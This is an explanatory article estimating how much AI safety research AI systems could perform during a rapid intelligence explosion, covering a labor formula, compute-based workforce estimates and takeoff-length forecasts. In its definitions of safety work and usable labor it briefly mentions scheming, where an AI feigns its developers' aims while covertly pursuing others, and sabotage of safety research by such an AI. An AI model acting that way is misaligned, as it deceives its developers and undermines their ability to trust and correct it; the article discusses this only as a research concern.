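# How much AI safety research could be done during a rapid intelligence explosion

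## What is being estimated, and in what units

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) driven by AI systems doing AI research. These systems could also do safety research, the study of how to keep AI from causing serious harm, in greater numbers and faster than people can. Several forecasters and safety researchers have tried to estimate how much safety research would fit between the point when AI automates AI research and the point when it becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The natural unit for these estimates is the researcher-year, the work one skilled human researcher does in a year.

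In the 1950s and 1960s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good saw that AI that helped with AI research would speed up that research and lead to better AI. In the modern version of this idea, which 80,000 Hours describes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a developer uses AI systems to improve its algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research. If doubling research effort on the same chips makes the algorithms at least twice as good, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to another until some other limit stops the process. If the return is lower, growth gradually stops. The evidence from past algorithmic research is consistent with both possibilities, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the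 return is high enough.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of the same process by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ties the fastest explosions to research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding helps less and less because the developer has limited computing power for experiments. The simulated outcomes range from a takeoff that lasts some months to one that stalls until more computing power is available.

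Safety research includes several kinds of work. Alignment researchers look for ways to train AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out what it computes and why it behaves as it does. Others test models for dangerous abilities and for misconduct, including scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing others. Researchers also study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how to make safeguards hold against users who try to persuade a model to ignore them. Some of this work needs little besides thought, while some also needs computing power and time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect abundant AI labor to speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation much more than fields that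 wait on slow or expensive experiments, so this difference matters for the estimate.

Quite different plans for advanced AI depend on how much safety research can be done during an intelligence explosion. A developer that plans to leave most alignment work to AI systems during the explosion needs enough good work to get done before superintelligence arrives. Other plans involve pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress at the frontier. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common capability limits and not cross any of them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, another leading developer, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." How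 long a developer would have to wait at such a limit depends on how fast safety research moves, which depends on how much labor goes into it and what that labor yields.

### A product summed over time

The quantity at issue is a product of five factors, summed over the takeoff period (the time from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence):

L = Σ N(t) × s(t) × q(t) × f(t) × u(t) × Δt

Here L is the total usable safety labor in researcher-years, and Δt is a short period of calendar time, such as a month, measured in years. N is the number of AI researchers at work, counting each running copy of a model as one. The speed multiplier, s, is how many times faster than a human one copy works. Quality, q, is the ratio of what a copy achieves in a given amount of working time to what a skilled human achieves in the same time. The safety share, f, is the fraction of this labor that the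 developer devotes to safety research. The usable fraction, u, is the share of that research that people can rely on, which excludes work that contains uncaught errors or that a scheming AI has sabotaged.

If all five factors stayed constant, the total would be their product times the length of the period, but they change over time, and some of them change together. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, a developer with twice the computing power for running AI systems can run twice as many AI researchers or double each one's serial reasoning time. It cannot do both with the same chips, so an estimate that combines a generous N from one source with a generous s from another may count the same hardware twice.

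*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines speed by how long a task takes. An AI at 30 times human speed finishes a coding task in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs, however fast it writes or "thinks". An AI that produces text at 60 times the human rate but takes twice as many steps therefore works at 30 times human speed. Estimating the speed factor s from its rate of text output alone would give 60 instead.

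Quality has no agreed scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate that a top researcher has roughly a fourfold advantage over a median one, but this covers only research taste. So a q of 1 means little unless we know which human is the standard, and a workforce of copies of the best researcher may be worth several times as many typical researchers.

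A single measure can combine several factors. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make an equivalent contribution. That figure already includes number, speed and quality, so multiplying it by a speed multiplier would count speed twice.

### Researcher-years, serial years and years of progress

If 100,000 AI agents, the number one explicit estimate assumes, all did safety research of human quality at 40 times human speed for six months, they would do 100,000 × 40 × 0.5 = 2 million researcher-years of work. But each agent would do only 40 × 0.5 = 20 serial years, where a serial year is a year's worth of thinking that one mind does in sequence. A million agents would do 20 million researcher-years in the same six months, but still only 20 serial years each. With 400,000 agents at 10 times human speed, the total would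 again be 2 million researcher-years, but each agent would do only five serial years.

The difference matters when one step needs the result of the step before. A million agents can split up a search through a million parts of a model, but not a line of theory in which each idea builds on the last. Even serial years may overstate how much research could be done, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that occupies the available chips for a month.

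Research can also be measured in years of progress at the human field's pace, and neither of the other two units converts directly into this one. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a progress multiplier, which is 5 if a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without it. Their forecast includes a "superhuman AI researcher" that matches the best human researcher, works 30 times faster, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. In a calendar year, this system would do 900 researcher-years of first-rate labor for each human researcher on the staff, and each copy would do 30 years of serial work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign the system a progress multiplier of 25, so the same calendar year would bring 25 years of progress.

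For a system with the same numbers and speed that is superhuman only at coding, they estimate a multiplier of just 5. They suppose it would speed up writing code about a hundredfold. But research also involves waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. The coder would speed those tasks up very little, so they would soon take up nearly all the time.

Estimates of how labor converts into progress differ sharply, even for small accelerations. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's figures on the effects of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guesses that overall AI progress doubles once staff work about 5 times faster. The AI Futures Project's model would put the requirement at around 8 times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed,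 which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times and considers far too high. Because these estimates of the labor needed to double progress span a factor of eight, researcher-years only loosely constrain years of progress. The estimates also concern capability research, which makes AI systems more able, and safety research may not convert at the same rate.

### The human baseline

The best recent count of humans working in technical AI safety, from 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents across some 70 organizations. (Two people who each work half-time make one full-time equivalent.) About 500 more work on policy, governance and advocacy. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work, gives the combined total of about 1,100.

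The compiler listed organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed intuitively how many people at each do safety work. This method misses university researchers who never describe their work as AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups. Successive versions of the count have also raised the figures for past years, by enough to suggest that the true number could be 1.5 to 2 times as large.

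In a separate count, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees, as reported in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count lists only 15 technical safety researchers. Growth over a few months cannot plausibly explain that gap, so the two counts must define safety work differently, and Mentat points out that Olson's category has no stated definition. Replacing the 2025 count's entries for these companies with Olson's figures raises the estimate of the technical field from about 600 people to about 900. The widest estimate, from 80,000 Hours, is "several thousand people", but it covers work on major AI risks generally.

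The 2 million researcher-years in the example equal about 3,300 years of the field's labor at its 2025 size if the field had 600 people that year, or nearly 700 years if it had 3,000. Neither figure measures years of progress. With a progress multiplier of 25, the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland give for superhuman AI researchers in capability work, the six months would bring 12.5 years of progress.

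### Where the period starts and ends

The AI Futures Project has defined a series of milestones that can serve as the ends of the takeoff period. The wording has shifted a little between its publications. In substance the milestones are these:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | It fully automates software engineering: the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. |
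| Superhuman AI Researcher | It fully automates AI research: a company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Artificial superintelligence | It exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

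Kokotajlo and Lifland place a superintelligent AI researcher twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best human researcher is four times as good as the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is sixteen times as good as the best.

By the autumn of 2026, AI had clearly begun to speed up AI research but had not taken it over. In the closest outside look so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Globaia, in a summary of the findings, adds that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could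 not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Based on METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

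Forecasts of takeoff length do not all cover the same period. In 2025, the AI Futures Project gave odds for the time from Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence, whereas part of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* covers the shorter span from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. 80,000 Hours uses "superintelligence" for AI that is more capable than humans, by any margin, at basically every cognitive task. None of these milestones refers to safety research. AI systems might become very helpful to human safety researchers well before they could do the whole job, including conceptual work, so the period is longer if it starts when AI becomes very helpful than if it starts at full automation.

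Moving the end of the period usually matters more than moving its start, because the workforce grows throughout. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, if current trends continue until AI matches human research effort, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. If it grows at exactly that rate through a twelve-month takeoff, and a constant share goes to safety, starting the count three months late removes about 5 percent of the safety labor, while superintelligence arriving three months early removes 58 percent.

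## How many AI researchers could run, and how fast

The size of the AI workforce depends on how many chips a developer has for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. A language model works through a task by producing tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, so a single division gives the first two factors of the estimate together:

number of copies × speed multiplier = tokens the chips produce in an hour ÷ tokens the model needs for an hour of human work

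The result is the number of people, working at normal speed, whose output the chips would match. The developer can get that output by running many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

### From chips to researchers

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated this from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Suppose OpenAI used 6 percent of its chips to run AI researchers, the share Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* for a leading developer in 2027.

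The remaining inputs come from an earlier calculation in which Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its model GPT-5. Epoch AI assumed that chips running such a model reach only 5 to 30 percent of their maximum speed. Each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations, two for every parameter the model uses. On a software task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically goes through 100,000 to 1 million tokens. With middling values of 10 percent, 250 billion operations and 300,000 tokens, the calculation runs:

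- 1.74 million chips × 1,979 trillion operations × 6% × 10% ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- ÷ 250 billion operations per token ≈ 83 million tokens a second, or 300 billion an hour
- ÷ 300,000 tokens per hour of human work ≈ 1 million people

These chips would do about a million hours of human work every hour. They can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so in a year they would do about 4.4 million researcher-years of work.

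The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 62,000 people's worth of work at the unfavorable end of all three of Epoch AI's ranges to 22 million at the favorable end. GPT-5 cannot replace a researcher, so the estimate applies to a future model that can and that costs the same to run as GPT-5.

Newer chips are much faster. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports that AMD's MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second with the model DeepSeek-R1 in a November 2026 benchmark. At 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, one such chip would match about 256 people, and fewer than 4,000 would match a million. But DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The calculation above assumes 125 billion, which would raise the requirement to about 13,000 chips. The benchmark was also an "offline" test, in which the chip receives all its requests at once and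 can batch them to maximize total output. A workforce run that way would have many copies, but each would be fairly slow.

### More copies or faster copies

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model from its memory. One reading serves every copy running on the chip, so the chip produces the most tokens in total when it runs as many copies as it can hold. But at every step the chip also has to read each copy's working memory, a record of the text that copy has processed so far. The more copies share the chip, the more slowly each one produces tokens.

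Dean considers a chip that a leading developer might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes would be left, enough for the working memory of 440 copies. The chip would have to read 16 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, so each copy would get 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies.

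At the other extreme, the developer spreads the model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share them. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls about fifteenfold.

The penalty for speed is milder under a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which a developer can replace k³ copies with one that is k² times faster. To get copies 25 times faster (k = 5), it would give up 125 copies for each fast one and lose four-fifths of the total labor. That could still be worthwhile for theoretical safety research, where serial years are scarcer than researcher-years, but not for work that copies can divide among themselves.

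Because memory matters so much, operations per second are a poor guide to how fast the workforce can grow. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Using this index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as capacity for 8-bit operations, which rose 2.6-fold.

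### Published figures for the whole workforce

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of Situational Awareness that a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers around 2027. He assumed tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about $1 an hour. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of about 200 million people. Aschenbrenner set aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

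Aschenbrenner added that the developer could instead run 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. He got this figure by starting from copies at 5 times human speed and applying Steinhardt's rule. This calculation seems to count speed twice. The earlier figure of 100 million already accounts for speed, so there would be only 20 million copies at 5 times human speed, and the rule would reduce these to about 220,000 at 100 times human speed. The essay's later figure of 100 million copies at 100 times human speed depends on large further gains in algorithms.

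Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, 300,000 AI copies run at about 20 times human thinking speed in early 2027, and 600,000 run at nearly twice that speed by the last quarter. But Dean's summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of the year. The last-quarter figures imply the equivalent of about 22 million people, while the summary's figures imply 50 million.

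*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, uses much smaller numbers. It simulates progress after AI takes over AI research, starting when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster. Its illustration begins with 30,000 copies as good as top experts, which would be the number for a company with 1,000 researchers. Together they would do 900,000 researcher-years of work a year. Redwood Research guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a developer could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which gives almost the same total.

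Both then track how the workforce changes over a million-fold gain in effective compute, which combines better algorithms and more chips in a single measure. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has grown tenfold on the same chips. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a million-fold gain would take about six years. How fast AI researchers could achieve it is a separate forecast.

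Redwood Research suggests that each tenfold gain in effective compute could be used to run three times as many copies, at 1.25 times the speed, and to make each copy better. Six such steps, a million-fold gain, give roughly 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast. Starting from Forethought's 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed, the result is 30 million copies at 120 times human speed, or 3.6 billion researcher-years a year. The amount of labor grows only about 4,000-fold because the rest of the gain goes into quality.

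The estimate with 100,000 safety agents at 40 times human speed falls between these extremes. Those agents would be only 5 percent of the workforce, so the total would be over 2 million agents, equal to 80 million people.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed multiplier | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, start | 30,000 | 30 | 0.9 million |
| Redwood Research, start | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million |
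| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 20 | 6 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 600,000 to 1 million | 37 to 50 | 22 to 50 million |
| Estimate with 100,000 safety agents | over 2 million | 40 | over 80 million |
| Situational Awareness, around 2027 | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |
| Forethought, after a million-fold gain | 30 million | 120 | 3.6 billion |
| Redwood Research, after the same gain | 20 million | 200 | 4 billion |

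The last column gives researcher-years per calendar year only if the speed multiplier already accounts for work on nights and weekends. Redwood Research's multiplier does, because it includes a factor of 3 for working all hours. The other factors are 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for flexible use of computing power and of cheaper, faster models. Redwood rounds the product, 60, down to 50. Aschenbrenner's 100 million leaves out the longer hours, and including them would multiply the yearly total by about four.

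### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how many tokens count as an hour of human work. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is 6,000 an hour, while Dean's figures imply about 41,000. Both are guesses at how fast people think, whereas the range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour comes from what GPT-5 used on tasks that people had also done. At 300,000 tokens an hour, Aschenbrenner's estimate falls from 100 million human equivalents to 2 million, and Dean's estimate for early 2027 falls from 6 million to about 0.8 million. Epoch AI applied both methods to the tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. It got 80 million digital workers using human thinking speed and 2.4 million to 24 million using measured token use. Its combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

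Even the measured range may be too low for research. It comes from software tasks, while a research project can take months and has no test that shows when the answer is right. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that tasks that take a skilled human longer also need more computing power, so the longest and hardest tasks are the first to fail on a fixed budget. If the tokens needed grow faster than the human hours, a workforce estimate based on short tasks overstates what the same chips can do on long ones. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at the same problem. Its first example is a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

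The share of chips that run researchers matters nearly as much. Aschenbrenner and Dean assume similar stocks of chips for 2027, since an A100 has about a third of the power of an H100 and Dean expects the leading developer to have the equivalent of 15 million H100s by the end of that year. But Aschenbrenner gives half of the chips to AI researchers, while Dean gives them 6 percent. Dean argues that running more researchers would leave too little computing power for their experiments. That limit applies less to safety work that needs little besides thought, so a developer could usefully assign more copies to it.

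The 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's estimate would take up all the chips that OpenAI used to serve customers in late 2025, about 44 percent of the total. A developer that moved those chips to research would give up revenue. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

Larger models reduce the number of copies that can run. Dean forecasts a model with 10 trillion parameters in early 2027, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion for each token. Dean's forecast still fits hundreds of thousands of copies on 6 percent of the chips because it includes specialized inference chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Dean also expects the model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models. Without either the specialized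 chips or the smaller model, the workforce would be much smaller.

When AI takes over AI research affects both how many chips are available and how efficient the models are. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. Another year at that rate would raise the worked example from 1 million people to about 4.5 million, even with no improvement in algorithms. World capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, so for some years a leading developer can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share.

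Timing may also explain most of the roughly ninetyfold gap between Forethought's 0.9 million people and the 80 million behind the 100,000 safety agents, since the two figures may describe an early and a later point in the same takeoff. Forethought defines its starting workforce as a 900-fold increase in research labor and does not claim that this is the most a developer could run. By Redwood Research's conversion, each tenfold gain in effective compute multiplies labor by 3.75, so a ninetyfold increase takes about three and a half such gains. That would take a few years at the recent rate of progress and less time during an intelligence explosion.

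### Agents at work in 2026

Real AI workforces are still far below all of these figures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If employees work 40 hours a week, that is between one and two agents running around the clock per employee, compared with 30 per researcher in Forethought's definition. The ratio covers all staff, not just researchers, and doesn't account for how fast the agents work or how good their work is.

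Data on computing power come closer to the forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of July. Most of the company's spending on computing power in 2025 went to research and training. If that still held in July, the 12 percent was more than 6 percent of the total, which is at least the share Dean forecast for 2027. This comparison is rough, because AI-driven research may include experiments that agents launch as well as running the agents.

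To get from today's agents to the forecast workforces, a developer would need agents that can do all of a researcher's job, and either more chips or models that take less compute to run. It would not have to devote most of its chips to the agents.

### Copies better than the best human

The totals in the table leave out quality, the third factor. This hardly matters at the start, because Redwood Research assumes that each copy is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After the million-fold gain in effective compute, the copies would be far better than anyone alive, and Redwood Research describes the difference in two ways.

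One way to measure an AI researcher's ability is by its rank among people in a profession. Moving from 1,000th best to 100th is a tenfold improvement. A tenfold improvement beyond first place means being as good as the best person on ten Earths. Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves rank about twentyfold, in addition to allowing more and faster copies. On that guess, after six tenfold increases, a copy would be about as good at typical research as the best person on a million Earths.

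The other way uses standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ability is spread. In a field of 2 million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Redwood Research expects each tenfold gain to add roughly 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the copies about six standard deviations above the best human. The evidence is thin. On exams that people also take, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Redwood Research thinks that ranks may describe progress better near the top of the human range, but that they understate progress above it. It argues that the best Go program developers could now build would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths.

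Such copies therefore cannot simply count as more people. Adding people to a field gets more work done, but it only slowly improves the odds that one of them is exceptional. Another billion ordinary researchers will probably not solve a problem that needs someone as good as the best researcher from a million Earths. But one brilliant researcher is little help when a problem needs a billion simple checks, and a copy far above human level may do no more of them than an ordinary copy.

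How much research ability matters also varies between fields. In AI research, high ability helps a lot, at least within the human range. Redwood Research warns that the gains could shrink soon after that, and that in some fields being six standard deviations better than the best human may not help much. Some safety research, such as searching transcripts for signs of scheming, needs many competent readers, while an unsolved problem in alignment theory may need an idea that no human would have.

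Forethought's simulation converts quality into numbers so that it can express all progress on one scale. It counts an improvement in algorithms as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every six months. It shortens this to three months on its own scale because it judges that using the savings to train a more capable AI is more useful than running twice as many copies. It calls this adjustment more speculative than the efficiency estimate. A count in human equivalents is therefore most meaningful early in the takeoff, when the copies resemble good human researchers, and becomes less meaningful as they surpass them.

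## How long the takeoff period might last

Forecasting the length of the takeoff period requires estimating how much research it would take to get from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence, and how fast AI systems would do that research. Forecasters usually measure the amount of research in the years humans would need to do it, and the speed as a multiple of the human pace. The main forecasts also assume that nobody slows down on purpose.

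### Human years divided by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a top programmer's work faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It ends with artificial superintelligence. For each step in between, they estimated how long the company's human researchers would take without AI help or more computing power. They then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

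Such an estimate relies heavily on judgment. For the first step, from the superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best researchers, because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for AI. They gave a 25 percent chance that the AI would only need new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. In another 30 percent, those tasks would also need much more computing power, and people would take about five years to make the algorithms efficient enough. The last 30 percent covers scientific obstacles, such as the lack of a quick test for good research comparable to the tests that show whether code works. They guessed about five years for these too, since AI researchers had overcome similar barriers within the past decade. Overall,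 they estimated a 15 percent chance of no delay, and otherwise a median of four years.

The later steps would take people far longer, but the multiplier would be much higher by then. Suppose it grows exponentially with progress, so that each further human year of work raises it by the same percentage. If a step takes H human years and the multiplier rises from a to b along the way, the calendar time is

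T = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a Superintelligent AI Researcher, H is 19 human years and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The step therefore takes 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) ÷ 2.30 ≈ 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. If the multiplier stayed at 25, it would take nine months. For the next step, to artificial superintelligence, H is 95 human years and the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, so the step takes 1.9 months.

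| Step | Human years (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time at the median | Calendar time at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 1.8 to 12 months |
| Superhuman to Superintelligent AI Researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 13 days to 6 years |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1.5 days to 1,700 years |

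The medians add up to about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that drew from the whole distributions and got a median of about a year, with superintelligence in April 2028 if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The simulated median is longer than the sum of the medians because the distributions have long upper tails. The 80 percent interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the median of the forecast it was based on.

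### Years of progress in a single year

Forethought's simulation estimates how much progress would occur in the year after AI takes over AI research if the developer got no new chips. Forethought does not define when the takeoff ends. Three uncertain inputs largely determine the simulation's estimate.

One factor is the initial speedup, which is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over AI research. "Software" here means everything except computing power, including algorithms and data. Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of just five AI researchers, whose guesses for overall progress averaged a fivefold speedup. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so this implies a tenfold speedup of software progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of speedup separately, their answers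 implied a 28-fold speedup.

The next input is r, the return to research. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The value of p is lower when researchers waste more effort by working in parallel. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If p is 0.5, for example, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 6 percent shorter than the last, while an r of 0.4 makes it 68 percent longer.

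The simulation also needs a limit on software efficiency, because with r above 1 the equations would otherwise produce infinite progress in a finite time. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches fundamental limits. It estimates that roughly the first 10,000-fold improvement would make AI training as efficient as human learning. Estimating how much further AI could improve involves a lot of guesswork.

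The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent rate would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening in less than four months are about 40 and 10 percent, respectively.

The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year figures. For software alone to produce three years of overall progress in one year, it must improve six times as fast as it has recently. Ten years of progress requires 20 times. Forethought assumes an initial speedup between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. That assumption alone gives a 60 percent chance of a speedup above 6 and a 17 percent chance of one above 20, so the one-year results would be almost the same if the pace never changed after the initial jump. The feedback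 loop matters more over shorter periods. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21 percent instead of 40, and ten years in four months would be impossible.

These results suggest a rough takeoff length. A million-fold gain in effective compute equals about six years of recent progress, and Forethought describes the AI researchers that would exist after it as superintelligent. The chance of reaching that level within a year must be between 20 and 60 percent. Forethought's model gives roughly a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast for *AI 2027*. Forethought considers 30 years of progress in one year out of reach without a completely new approach to building AI.

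### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model includes growth in the developer's computing power, which the old forecast held fixed. To estimate how quickly research taste improves, it uses historical data on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures.

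This second change made the forecast takeoff slower. In the old forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings took only about three times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. In practice, more chips and better coding also speed up takeoff. The new model still gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

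Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence in under a year and a 60 percent chance in under three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent, which Lifland adjusted for factors it leaves out. Lifland raised the three-year figure so much mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the rest of the economy. Those take longer to have an effect than better software does, but they could keep a takeoff going when it would otherwise stall.

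The result depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at research taste. In the spring 2026 version, Kokotajlo's median settings gave a takeoff of about a year. Changing only this parameter, from Kokotajlo's 3.0 to Lifland's 2.1, lengthened it to 1.75 years. By August, Lifland had raised his estimate to 2.3 after seeing unpublished results from a test of research taste, while Kokotajlo stayed at 3.0.

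Forecasts of when takeoff starts have also moved. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the December model, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier, because some of the same parameters affect both. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shorten at least as quickly as in the old forecast, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. Kokotajlo is not sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster, because developers would have far more chips later, which could make a later takeoff extremely fast.

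In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a delay that the model had left out. A better algorithm doesn't improve an AI's capabilities until the developer trains a new AI with it. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also adjusted the results for the span from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, setting a minimum length of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. Halstead gave each takeoff a maximum length as well, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for automated chip production.

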